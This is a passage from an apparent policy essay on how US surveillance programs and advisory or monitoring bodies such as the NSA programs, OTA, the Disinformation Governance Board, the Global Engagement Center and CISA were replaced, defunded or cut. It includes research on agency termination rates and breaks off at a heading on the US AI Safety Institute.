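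Maven then grew well beyond what Google's employees had objected to. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines many kinds of military data on one screen and helps officers choose targets. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that Palantir won a five-year contract in May 2024 to extend the system to thousands of users at five major military commands. The contract was worth up to $480 million, and the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion a year later.

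A Pentagon official said more than 100,000 personnel were using the Maven Smart System by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). These figures show that the military wants the system, but not how accurate it is or how often users rely on it for serious decisions.

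Google also changed its position in February 2025, when it removed the promise not to develop AI for weapons from its principles. The commitment its employees had won lasted less than seven years, and the Pentagon turned out not to need Google.

A similar refusal could be harder for the Pentagon to cope with now. Google supplied only one part of a project that had several contractors, but the military has since built much of its data analysis around Palantir. In August 2026 the Pentagon gave Palantir up to $244 million in work without competition, according to *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026). Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg also told defense agencies in a memo to find uses for Palantir's software, but did not give the justification normally required for skipping competition. Officials declined to answer many questions about the memo, according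 to *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (Vincent, 2026).

Palantir shows no sign of wanting to leave, so pressure is more likely to come from Congress. By November 2026, the company had begun to emphasize protecting civilians. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) connects this change with the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington.

### The NSA got email records under other powers

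After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect records of Americans' emails in bulk. The records showed who wrote to whom and when, but not what the messages said. The Justice Department questioned the program's legality in 2004, and several senior officials threatened to resign. Bush halted the collection until the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, authorized it. The court relied on a law on pen registers, devices that record the numbers a phone dials (Farivar (2015), in *Official*).

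The court limited the kinds of data the NSA could collect and how analysts could use it. In 2009 it emerged that the NSA had broken these limits, and the agency suspended the program until mid-2010. It ended the program for good in December 2011 and deleted the data. When the public learned of the program in 2013, the government said the program had stopped for "operational and resource reasons." The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, said the program had not done what was needed to stop terrorist attacks, the Press Herald reported.

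Another reason for ending the program was that "other authorities" could meet some of the same intelligence needs, according to a report by the NSA's inspector general described in *File Says N.S.A. Found Way to Replace Email Program* (Savage (2015)). The report gave four reasons, but the government blacked out the other three. It was one of ten redacted documents that a government lawyer sent to The New York Times after the newspaper sued for NSA documents (Krause (2015)).

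The inspector general named two alternatives to the domestic program. The first was collection abroad, where the surveillance court has little say over what the NSA does. Emails between Americans often travel through foreign cables, so the NSA can collect records of them without collecting anything inside the United States. It had long barred its analysts from using Americans' records gathered this way, but it dropped that rule in November 2010, about a year before it closed the domestic program. The second was a 2008 law that allows the NSA to collect the messages of particular foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants, including their emails to and from Americans.

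Timothy Edgar, a former intelligence privacy official, told Savage that after the 2010 change, collecting the records at home was "no longer worth the effort." The order of events supports this explanation, although the three missing reasons may have mattered as much. Alexander's explanation may also be true, because a program that adds little is easier to drop when another source does part of its job. Savage calls the new arrangement a "functional equivalent," while the inspector general claimed more narrowly that it met certain needs. No publicly available data show how many Americans' records the NSA collected before and after the change.

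The pressure behind this replacement came from government lawyers, the court and a few senators with access to secret briefings. Public anger could not have caused it, because the public did not know about the program until 2013. The restrictions made one legal power harder to use, but the NSA could avoid them by changing its own internal rule, without a vote by legislators or approval from an outside court. The agency later turned to commercial data brokers as well, and in December 2023 it confirmed to Senator Ron Wyden that it was buying some Americans' internet records from them.

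### Phone records were not worth the cost

The NSA also collected records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Snowden's first disclosure, in June 2013, revealed this program, and the outcry led Congress to pass the USA Freedom Act in June 2015. Under the act, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the surveillance court's approval to obtain them. It could get only the call records of a particular suspect and of everyone the suspect had been in contact with. The NSA still obtained more than 500 million records this way in 2017.

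In 2018 the NSA found that companies had been sending it records it had no right to receive. It could not separate them from the rest, so it deleted everything it had collected under the new law. It shut the program down in early 2019.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog for counterterrorism programs, later examined what the NSA had gained. The program had cost about $100 million over four years and led to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. After one of those reports, the FBI looked into a person and decided to take no further action. The other led to a foreign intelligence investigation, but the board did not reveal its subject or result, according to NWA Online's *$100M NSA effort generates few leads*.

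In January 2014, before Congress restricted the program, the board found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States. This suggests that the program had little value even before the restrictions, although its supporters might argue that the restrictions made it useless.

The NSA gave up the domestic collection of phone records on its own before its legal power ran out, but the Trump administration still asked Congress to renew the power in case the agency wanted it again. Congress failed to agree on a bill, and the law expired on March 15, 2020, except for investigations already under way. The NSA may still get some Americans' phone records from its collection abroad, as it does with email records, so the public cannot be sure that nothing replaced the program.

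Low value had not been enough to end the program earlier. The NSA had collected phone records in bulk for 14 years and learned little from them, but the program was secret for about the first 12, so few people could ask what it achieved. After 2015 the agency had to work through phone companies and the court, and it lost three years of records because of mistakes in the companies' data. Officials then had their own reason to ask whether the results justified the trouble.

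## What happens to advisory and monitoring bodies that lose one party's support?

The NSA and the Pentagon could often find another way to get a capability they had lost. A body that only advises, assesses or warns has less protection, because officials can usually carry on without its reports. Four such American bodies lost their money, their legal mandate or many of their staff after Republicans turned against them. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, and GAO slowly took up part of its work. The Department of Homeland Security dropped a disinformation board in 2022, within months of announcing it. The State Department closed an office that tracked foreign propaganda in 2025. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) survived, but it gave up its work on election falsehoods and lost nearly a third of its staff.

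### Congress hired its own technology advisers

In the 1960s, members of Congress often had to judge large scientific programs on the word of the people seeking money for them. Representative Chuck Mosher complained in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies' experts. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) that year to get early warning of the likely benefits and harms of new technology. OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

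The board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and its chair alternated between the two chambers. Committee chairs, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could request a study. Staff put experts and interested groups with differing views on the same panel, and the reports laid out options without recommending one. OTA's budget was public and it published most of its work, so it would have done well on the tests of transparency.

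OTA's annual appropriation grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, though adjusted for inflation it peaked in 1992. Congress capped OTA's staff at 143 starting in fiscal 1985. OTA relied heavily on outside contractors, which probably explains why budget documents list about 200 people in the early 1990s.

### Critics called it biased, slow and unnecessary

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took most of a decade to earn trust, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). By 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a New York Times columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the agency. Board members had their own aides working inside OTA. The board then stepped back from hiring and choosing panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, tried to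 keep OTA out of partisan fights.

The most damaging dispute concerned President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 OTA published a skeptical paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defense secretary. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw it, and OTA refused. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls that year but accused some of its staff of setting out to discredit the shield. Experts from the missile program and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the paper's accuracy. Three reviewers chosen by Gibbons defended it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defense. Senator Jesse Helms was still calling OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted" in 1988.

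A dispute over one subject is weak evidence that hundreds of other documents were biased. But Republicans also had a more general reason for distrust, because Democrats controlled the House from OTA's founding until 1995 and so chaired all the House committees that could request studies. Even if every report was fair, Democrats had more say over what OTA examined. According to a later report for the Wilson Center, a research institute, no technology assessment can be fully objective, because analysts make value judgments when they decide what to study and how to frame it.

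Both supporters and opponents complained that OTA was slow, since a full assessment could take 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. Supporters replied that OTA staff also gave briefings, testified and wrote short memos while a study was under way. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, argued in 2006 that many of the reports were still useful. That is a good defense of their quality, but it doesn't answer the complaint that reports came too late for the votes they were meant to inform.

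Critics from both parties also said that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Senator Jim Sasser, a Democrat who oversaw OTA's funding, said in 1979 that colleagues' repeated questions about duplication made him doubt the need for the office.

### Congress stopped the money but kept the law

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 on a promise of smaller government. The Senate Republican Policy Committee proposed eliminating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and suggested the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of its duties, according to the essay *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, conceded that OTA "has done a good job" but argued that other agencies could do the same work. The Harvard Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) describes the cut as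 largely symbolic. The office cost very little by federal standards, but closing it let members show they were willing to cut Congress's own budget.

Some Republicans tried to save the work. Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving it to the Congressional Research Service with $15 million instead of $22 million and 140 jobs instead of 190. The service's own history quotes a Senate committee report saying that the House adopted the transfer, but says elsewhere that Houghton's amendment did not pass. The Senate committee objected that a merger would "substantially harm" the Congressional Research Service, and the final law did not include one.

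President Bill Clinton vetoed the first version of the spending bill because he objected to Congress funding its own operations before it had finished the rest of the budget, not to protect OTA. An identical bill later became law and gave OTA $3.6 million to close down. The office shut on September 29, 1995, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*.

Because Congress never repealed the 1972 act, OTA still exists in law, but it has no board, director, employees or money. Congress could restart it with a single appropriation, though it would also have to appoint a new board, and the new director would have to find offices and hire a full staff. The old reports remain available in archives at Princeton University and the Federation of American Scientists.

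### Attempts to bring OTA back have failed since 2001

Members of both parties have tried to revive the office, usually for much less than it used to cost.

| Year | Proposal | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Holt's bill, 87 cosponsors | $20 million a year | No action in committee |
| 2003 | Holt's bill, 65 cosponsors | $20 million a year | No action in committee |
| 2007 | Part of an energy bill by Senator Chuck Hagel | $25 million a year | No action in committee |
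| 2011 and 2014 | Holt's amendments | $2.5 million | Rejected |
| 2016 | Representative Mark Takano's amendment | $2.5 million | Rejected, 179 to 223 |
| 2019 | House spending bill | $6 million | Passed the House, dropped from the final law |
| 2025 | Request by 34 House Democrats | $6 million | OTA still unfunded in late 2026 |
| 2026 | Bill by Takano and four others | None specified | Introduced in October |

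The 2019 attempt to revive OTA came closest to succeeding. But Congress had also asked the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises governments on management, to review the scientific advice Congress receives. The reviewers recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating a small new advisory office. They did not evaluate reviving OTA, partly because Congress had gone so long without agreeing to do so. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) attributes the loss of the $6 million largely to this review. Rep. Sean Casten (2019), who supported reviving OTA, said that closing it "didn't save the government a dime" and questioned whether the reviewers should have considered the politics at all.

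Congress has revived a similar body, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on their procedures. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, as it did OTA, and brought it back in 2009 with $1.5 million, less than any of the amounts requested for OTA.

Supporters have adapted their proposals to the old criticisms. In 2025 they asked for money to restore OTA (Capitol Hill Citizen, 2025), but the 2026 bill would replace it with a Congressional Office of Technology. The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO to avoid duplication (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). One of the five sponsors, Jay Obernolte, is a Republican. Takano said in the sponsors' announcement that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future" (Rep. Don Beyer, 2026, *Reps. Takano,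 Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*). The bill had only about two months to pass before the session ended.

### GAO does much of OTA's old job

In 2001 Congress set aside up to $500,000 for GAO to try a single technology assessment. GAO studied the use of biometrics, such as fingerprints, at the border, and published its report in November 2002. It issued only 16 assessments between 2002 and April 2020, and none from May 2005 to June 2010.

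At Congress's urging, GAO created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019. The team started with 49 people and had 129 by July 2022, according to GAO (2022). That was close to OTA's old limit of 143 staff, though GAO's team also helps with audits. By March 2025 the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers, and it had advised Congress more than 90 times in 2024, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025).

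GAO's explainers and consultations address the complaint that OTA was too slow. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) reports that during the debate over the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes computer chip factories, the GAO team compiled more than 70 policy options on the chip shortage and briefed committees. That list also weakens an earlier criticism that GAO's reports, unlike OTA's, offered few policy options.

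Another difference is that GAO is mainly an auditor, and in 2019 two policy groups, the Lincoln Network and Demand Progress, doubted that its culture would suit questions about values or the distant future. The team also has no board of legislators from both parties to defend it and no law of its own, since Congress set it up through instructions in spending reports. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) was still proposing to authorize the team and make it permanent.

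The law establishing OTA remains in force, but the office has no funding. GAO's technology assessment team is funded without a law of its own, which exposes it to the kind of cut that ended OTA. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, which argues for OTA's return, warned that proposed cuts would put an estimated 2,200 GAO jobs at risk and could eliminate technology assessment there. The biotechnology commission still referred to the team's existing work in 2026, so the team had not been eliminated by then.

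### The Disinformation Governance Board never got started

OTA had two decades to build a reputation before it lost its funding, while the Disinformation Governance Board had a few weeks. The Department of Homeland Security announced the board in spring 2022 to coordinate the department's responses to false information that threatened the country's people and infrastructure, according to CNN (2022). Bloomberg Government's *Council Urges Mayorkas to End Embattled Disinformation Board* reports that the board was meant to set guardrails for work the department had been doing for years.

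Critics of the disinformation board objected to a security department with its own police forces judging which speech was true. They said the board's mission was unclear and that it could discourage people from speaking freely online. Conservatives led the attack, but civil liberties advocates and some current and former officials joined in, according to Crime and Justice News' *Homeland Security Agency Cancels Disinformation Board*. A later administration could have used the board more aggressively, and the department had given the public little reason to trust its limits, so the critics' argument did not depend on proof that the board would censor anyone.

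Defenders replied that the board would have restrained the department and that much of the opposition was based on falsehoods. The department paused the board in May, and its director, Nina Jankowicz, resigned. This followed weeks of free speech concerns and "frenzied conspiracy theories," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DHS suspends its new disinformation board amid free speech questions* (2022). The title of a summary by Georgetown's Free Speech Project, *Government disinformation board succumbs to disinformation* (2022), reflects the defenders' view. But the department had also explained the board badly, and The Washington Times (2022) called its introduction "botched."

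Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas ended the disinformation board on August 24, 2022, after an outside advisory council concluded that the department did not need a separate board. HSToday reported that the council also found countering disinformation critical to the department's missions, and that the department promised to keep addressing such threats. The work therefore continued without the body meant to supervise it. Similarly, when Congress cut Total Information Awareness, the privacy research lost its funding.

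### The Global Engagement Center lost its mandate and then its staff

The State Department's Global Engagement Center worked to counter propaganda aimed at foreign audiences, first from terrorist groups and later from Russia, China and Iran. Its legal mandate had an expiry date, so its opponents did not need to pass a law to end it. Congress let the mandate lapse in December 2024, while Joe Biden was still president. The department then continued some of the work under a new name, the Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference office.

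This renaming kept the work going for less than four months. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the new office, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. The department put all 40 employees on paid leave as a first step toward removing them. It had fired about 80 contractors the month before and canceled nearly all the related contracts, according to The Independent's *Trump admin closes State Department office battling foreign disinformation*. This is the clearest termination of the four because the office lost its staff, contracts and purpose together.

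Rubio said the State Department's foreign disinformation center had cost more than $50 million a year and had spent millions to "silence and censor" Americans, as quoted in The Christian Post's *Trump admin closes State Dept foreign disinformation office*. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called it "an un-American assault on free speech" in the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025). The center did identify some American websites and social media accounts as amplifying misinformation, according to AP's *The State Department closes the office that flags disinformation*. An official label can scare away readers and advertisers even if the department never orders anyone to delete an article. Several lawsuits accused the center of censorship, according to The Hill's *Rubio ends controversial State Department hub tracking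 foreign disinformation*.

Defenders answered that the center identified foreign propaganda and had no power to remove anything. Foreign campaigns often spread through American accounts, so analysts who ignored those accounts would miss much of what they were supposed to track. Democrats argued that closing the center would leave Russia and China freer to shape opinion around the world. These points support having such a center, but they do not settle whether it should have publicly named American outlets, a practice Congress could have banned while keeping the rest of the center's work.

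### CISA gave up its work on election falsehoods

CISA, founded in 2018, helps protect computer networks and other infrastructure, including election systems. In 2020 it ran a website that corrected rumors about voting. When state officials reported false posts about elections, its staff forwarded the reports to social media companies. President Donald Trump fired its first director, Chris Krebs, in November 2020, after Krebs rejected claims of widespread election fraud.

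Critics argued that complying with a request from a federal security agency is never entirely voluntary. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may remove lawful posts to avoid trouble, and the people who wrote them may never learn why. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that CISA had probably violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused their injuries. It did not decide whether officials had broken the law.

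Defenders said the companies made their own decisions and often left posts up. They also said that a false post about a polling place or an election date can keep people from voting, and that local officials usually learn of it first. CISA had stopped forwarding reports by the 2022 elections, but the opposition continued. In February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office, the agency put employees who had worked to counter election falsehoods on leave and paused its wider election security work for a review.

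The cuts then went far beyond that small group. Nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the agency, had quit or been fired by August 2026, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). The election dispute cannot explain all of these losses, because the administration was shrinking much of the government at the same time. Officials planned to hire 300 people to fill gaps, but the president's fiscal 2027 budget proposed cutting nearly 900 more positions and over $700 million.

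Members of both parties worried about the cuts to CISA's workforce, but Republicans approved some of them, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026). House Democrats asked GAO to investigate, saying little was known about how CISA had replaced the lost expertise. Industry leaders and local officials had already told one senator that the agency was slower to respond.

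### Did these bodies lack anyone who needed them?

One possible explanation is that no operational agency depended on these bodies, so nobody had a reason to take them over. When the Pentagon closed its TALON database, military bases still had threats to report, and the FBI took the reports. By contrast, no agency needed an OTA study to do its job. The Federation of American Scientists makes the related argument that OTA closed because too few members of Congress ever used it.

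OTA's history supports this only in part. Houghton proposed a new home for it, but senators objected to protect the Congressional Research Service. Six years later, Congress was paying GAO to try the same kind of study. Many members evidently saw some value in the work, but few needed it enough to prioritize it in a budget fight.

CISA's case is harder to explain this way. State and local officials used its help and asked for more, but they did not control its budget. By contrast, other parts of the Department of Homeland Security were already doing the Disinformation Governance Board's work, so they lost almost nothing when it closed.

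The nature of the critics' objections seems to matter more. OTA's opponents complained about its speed, cost and alleged bias, but most accepted that Congress needed technical advice, so GAO could provide it without reviving the dispute. Many critics of the disinformation offices thought the government should not do such work at all, so moving it to another agency would not have satisfied them. Even university researchers came under pressure, including those at Stanford and the University of Washington who had tracked false claims about the 2020 election and reported some to social media companies. Stanford cut back its program in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional demands for documents, though the University of Washington continued its research. Microsoft and other companies publish their own findings on foreign propaganda, but they were already doing so before the government offices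 closed, and they choose what to reveal.

The government also still needed the work done abroad after it closed the office that did it. In 2026 the administration told American diplomats to counter foreign propaganda. Lawfare pointed out that the office Rubio had closed a year earlier could have coordinated the effort.

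## How long do government bodies last, and what shortens their lives?

Political scientists have measured how often government bodies end by tracking long lists of ordinary agencies rather than famous cases. About six in ten of the US federal agencies created from 1946 to 1997 had ended by the close of 1997, and nearly 4 percent of existing agencies ended each year. The risk was about two-thirds higher when a different party held the White House than at the agency's creation, and about half as high if Congress had created the agency by law. In most cases another agency took over the work, so few of these endings were terminations in the strict sense.

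### Two counts that disagree

In his 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the organizations inside the US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 421 organizations in the two groups, only 27 had died. All 27 were from the 1923 group, which lost about 15 percent of its members in 50 years. Kaufman concluded that government organizations are not immortal but are very durable.

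*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) found that far more agencies had ended. Lewis used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of abolished agencies, to list agencies created from 1946 to 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 had ended. The article gives this as 62 percent, but it works out to 59 percent, which matches the figure in Lewis's later work.

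Much of the disagreement comes from the samples. Kaufman's method missed every organization created after 1923 and closed before 1973. One example is the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender founded during the Depression and closed in the 1950s. Kaufman would have missed it anyway, because he examined only the executive departments and the corporation was outside them. Lewis followed each agency from its creation, so short-lived agencies were included.

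The periods also differ. Lewis thought that agencies founded before 1933 were more likely to have been created by law, which would make them more durable. People may also overrate the durability of old agencies because they remember the ones that still exist and forget others, such as the Grain Futures Administration and the US Shipping Board.

The number of deaths also depends on what counts as one. Lewis counted an agency as dead if it lost its name, location and functions together, even when some of its staff and work continued, but not if it only changed its name or moved whole into a larger agency. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they eliminated the Bureau of Mines, a science agency in the Interior Department, along with its staff and most of its functions. They also ended the National Biological Service, another science agency in the department, but most of its staff and functions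 went to the US Geological Survey. Both count as deaths under Lewis's rule, though only the Bureau of Mines comes close to a strict termination.

Some agencies were abolished even though their supporters got what they wanted. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it abolished four smaller narcotics agencies, and supporters of tougher drug enforcement gained a stronger agency. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, counts these four among the abolished agencies and notes that the functions of such agencies almost always go to other agencies. A count of only the agencies whose work stopped altogether would be much lower.

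### From a survival share to a yearly risk

The two counts are easier to compare as hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance that a body still alive at the start of a year is ended during it. If the rate *h* is the same every year, the share *S* of bodies that survive *t* years is

S = (1 − h)<sup>t</sup>

About 85 percent of the organizations in Kaufman's 1923 sample survived 50 years. If the yearly termination rate *h* was constant, it was about 0.3 percent (0.85 = (1 − *h*)<sup>50</sup>, so *h* ≈ 0.0032).

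Lewis's agencies began at different times, so the better way to calculate their death rate is to divide the deaths by the total number of years that the agencies were at risk. The Office of Technology Assessment, for example, contributes 23 of these agency-years. Lewis's main analysis has 251 deaths in 6,477 agency-years, a rate of 3.9 percent a year. The previous formula would give about 1.7 percent, which is too low because it assumes that all the survivors had lasted the full 51 years, when many were only a few years old in 1997.

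The two rates give a two-year-old body very different prospects:

| | Kaufman's count | Lewis's 2002 count |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard rate | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| Chance of surviving the next 5 years | 98% | 82% |
| Chance of ending within 5 years | 2% | 18% |

Supporters of a new body could almost ignore the danger at Kaufman's rate, but Lewis's rate means they should expect nearly one body in five to end before it is seven years old. Lewis's rate is the better guide for a young body, because Kaufman's 1923 organizations had already survived long enough to be included in his first count.

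Both calculations wrongly assume that a body's age and circumstances do not affect its chance of survival. A constant rate of 3.9 percent a year implies that only 14 percent of agencies would last 50 years. In Lewis's 2004 model, which lets the risk change with age, about 25 percent of agencies that do not regulate anything last that long, as does a higher share of those that do. The constant rate therefore overstates the risk to older agencies.

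### The first year is not the most dangerous

*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) proposes that an agency's risk of being closed starts low, rises, and then falls. Political scientists had previously assumed that the risk is highest at birth and falls steadily as the agency gains allies. Closing an agency costs money and is hard to undo, so politicians wait to see how it performs. They learn mostly from rare events such as scandals and visible failures, so at first they have little evidence against it. The risk should rise as failures come to light, then fall among the agencies that have avoided serious trouble.

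Carpenter and Lewis tested this on Lewis's data after removing agencies that were meant to be temporary. Of the remaining 398 agencies, 227 had ended by the close of 1997. In the model that assumes least about how risk changes with age, the risk peaked in the second or fifth year, when the odds of ending were about twice those for agencies in their first year or more than 20 years old. A two-year-old body is entering this high-risk period, so its chance of surviving five years is probably somewhat below 82 percent.

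The evidence for a safe first year is weak, because the difference in risk between the first and fifth years barely meets the loosest common standard of statistical significance. The timing of the peak in risk is also uncertain. The article gives it as five years in the abstract and 12 in the conclusion, because different models produced different results. The later decline is better supported, since the risk in several years between the ninth and the sixteenth was clearly lower than in the fifth.

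Age cannot explain the whole gap between Kaufman's and Lewis's rates. Lewis's overall rate is about 12 times Kaufman's, but even at the age when risk peaked, it was only about twice that of agencies over 20 years old. Creation by law roughly halves the risk, which is also too small an effect to close the gap. The rest probably comes from Kaufman's restriction to executive departments and from differences in how he and Lewis treated reorganized bodies.

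### Party change and legal protection

Lewis's 2004 article covers nearly the same agencies as the 2002 article but examines whether insulation from the president's control helps an agency survive. The table, calculated from the article's published coefficients, shows how much each factor changed an agency's yearly risk of termination when the others stayed the same.

| Factor | Change in yearly risk |
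|---|---|
| Agency designed to be temporary | More than 4 times as high |
| War | 2.3 times as high |
| Agency run by a board or commission | Twice as high |
| White House held by a different party than at creation | 65% higher |
| Same party controls Congress and the White House | 60% higher |
| Fixed terms for the agency's leaders | 37% lower |
| Agency created by law, not executive action | 46% lower |
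| Rule limiting how many leaders may come from one party | 54% lower |
| Agency regulates an industry or activity | 55% lower |
| Budget request avoids normal White House review | 70% lower |

In Lewis's 2002 data, agencies faced an unfriendly president, meaning one from a different party, in about 46 percent of agency-years, and this raised their risk of termination by 67 percent. If the average annual rate of 3.9 percent combines friendly and unfriendly years in that proportion, the rate is about 3.0 percent under a friendly president and 4.9 percent under an unfriendly one. At those rates, about 86 percent of agencies would survive five friendly years and 78 percent would survive five unfriendly ones.

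Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of being abolished more than tripled when one party lost both Congress and the White House to the other. A new House majority made little difference by itself. Under divided government, an agency's defenders are more likely to control at least one branch, and they can often block its abolition.

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, studied federal programs rather than agencies. They found that programs were often ended or restructured, and argued that Congress is most likely to kill, change or cut a program when its party makeup differs greatly from that of the Congress that created the program. A body that depends on one program's money may therefore lose that money while the agency around it survives.

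How an agency is created strongly affects how long it lasts. A president or department head can often undo what a predecessor set up by order, but usually needs Congress to abolish an agency created by law. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies created by presidential order had the highest yearly risk of being ended. They estimated that the risk was about a third lower for agencies created by a department's own order and about two-thirds lower for those created by law.

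The protections in the table also made a difference over the long run. In Lewis's 2004 model, nearly 60 percent of agencies whose budgets avoided White House review would survive 50 years, compared with about 20 percent of the rest. Fixed terms raised 50-year survival only from about 25 to 35 percent, and this result is the least certain. Commissions did badly unless they also had fixed terms and party limits, perhaps because critics saw them as slow and inefficient.

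These results do not prove that adding a protection to a weak agency would save it. Congress may give the strongest protections to agencies that already have powerful friends, and those friends may be what keeps the agencies alive. Lewis allowed for each agency's type of work and for divided government when it was created, but did not directly measure its outside support. Lewis's explanation is that protected agencies follow policies closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close them. Fixed terms and party limits fit this explanation, because they do not make an agency harder to abolish. The explanation also implies that protection from the president does little to protect an agency from Congress. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, even though the office was free from White House budget review.

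The evidence on money and ideology is less consistent. Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies were less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was large, which fits their argument that closing an agency has high upfront costs. They also found that closure was more likely under Republican presidents, as Lewis had in 2002, but that difference disappears in Lewis's 2004 model.

### British ministers close their predecessors' agencies

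Ending a public body should be easier in Britain, where the government normally has a majority in Parliament and no separately elected president can block it. Two British studies reached different conclusions about the role of politics.

*The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) studied executive agencies, which deliver services for ministries, from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially agencies that attracted a lot of media attention. Missing performance targets did not make an agency more likely to close, which suggests that good performance does little to protect an agency from a minister who wants to make a visible change. The replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that relied less on money from the government's budget had some protection.

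Greasley and Hanretty, in *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, examined 723 bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. They found that a body faced no greater risk of termination when the government's policies differed more from those of the government that created it. The risk was higher under right-wing governments and when public debt was high. The debt finding is the opposite of the American result on deficits.

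The two studies may not conflict, because they cover different bodies and test different kinds of change. A new minister from the same party can still want to replace a predecessor's agency. Power passed from one party to the other only once in the second study's 23 years, in 1997, so that study could not test the effect of a change of party well. Greasley and Hanretty suggest that it harms governments to close bodies meant to show that decisions are fair, expert or free from political pressure. Regulators lasted longer than bodies that represented consumers or other groups, and bodies with executive functions lasted longer than those that only gave advice.

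The British researchers also defined death more broadly than Lewis did. They counted mergers, splits and absorption into another body, because any of these can destroy the reputation that made a body's judgments credible. For example, they treated the Independent Television Commission as dead when the Office of Communications replaced it in 2003, although broadcasting regulation continued. The median age of the bodies that ended was ten years.

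### A body that goes quiet still counts as alive

All of these studies record whether a body exists, not whether the public can see what it does. An agency that stops publishing its results, loses its best staff or gives up its most controversial work still counts as surviving. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, would count as a survivor despite its heavy staff losses. The Office of Technology Assessment counts as abolished, although anyone can still read its old reports.

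Carpenter and Lewis considered counting agencies that budget cuts had left ineffective, but decided against it, arguing that such cases are rare and that deep cuts often come shortly before formal abolition. That is reasonable for a study of abolition. But if opponents can get what they want by cutting an agency's staff or limiting what it publishes, they don't need to abolish it, and the count omits the cases that matter most for opacity.

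A government body can survive and still change a great deal, as Britain's Food Standards Agency did. The government that took office in 2010 was reportedly considering abolishing the agency, but ministers kept it and took away its responsibility for food labeling and for checking that food matches its description. When shops were later found selling horse meat as beef, the National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee linked the scandal to those changes.

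The American lists also leave out many of the bodies most relevant to technology policy. Lewis excluded advisory commissions, research institutions and offices too small to appear in the government directory. The US center for testing AI models, a small unit within NIST, would probably not have qualified. Secret programs do not appear either, so the lists could not have shown Total Information Awareness research continuing under code names. Lewis's data stop in 1997, so they cannot show whether the staff cuts and closures of 2025 have made American agencies less durable.

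## What happened to the US AI Safety Institute?

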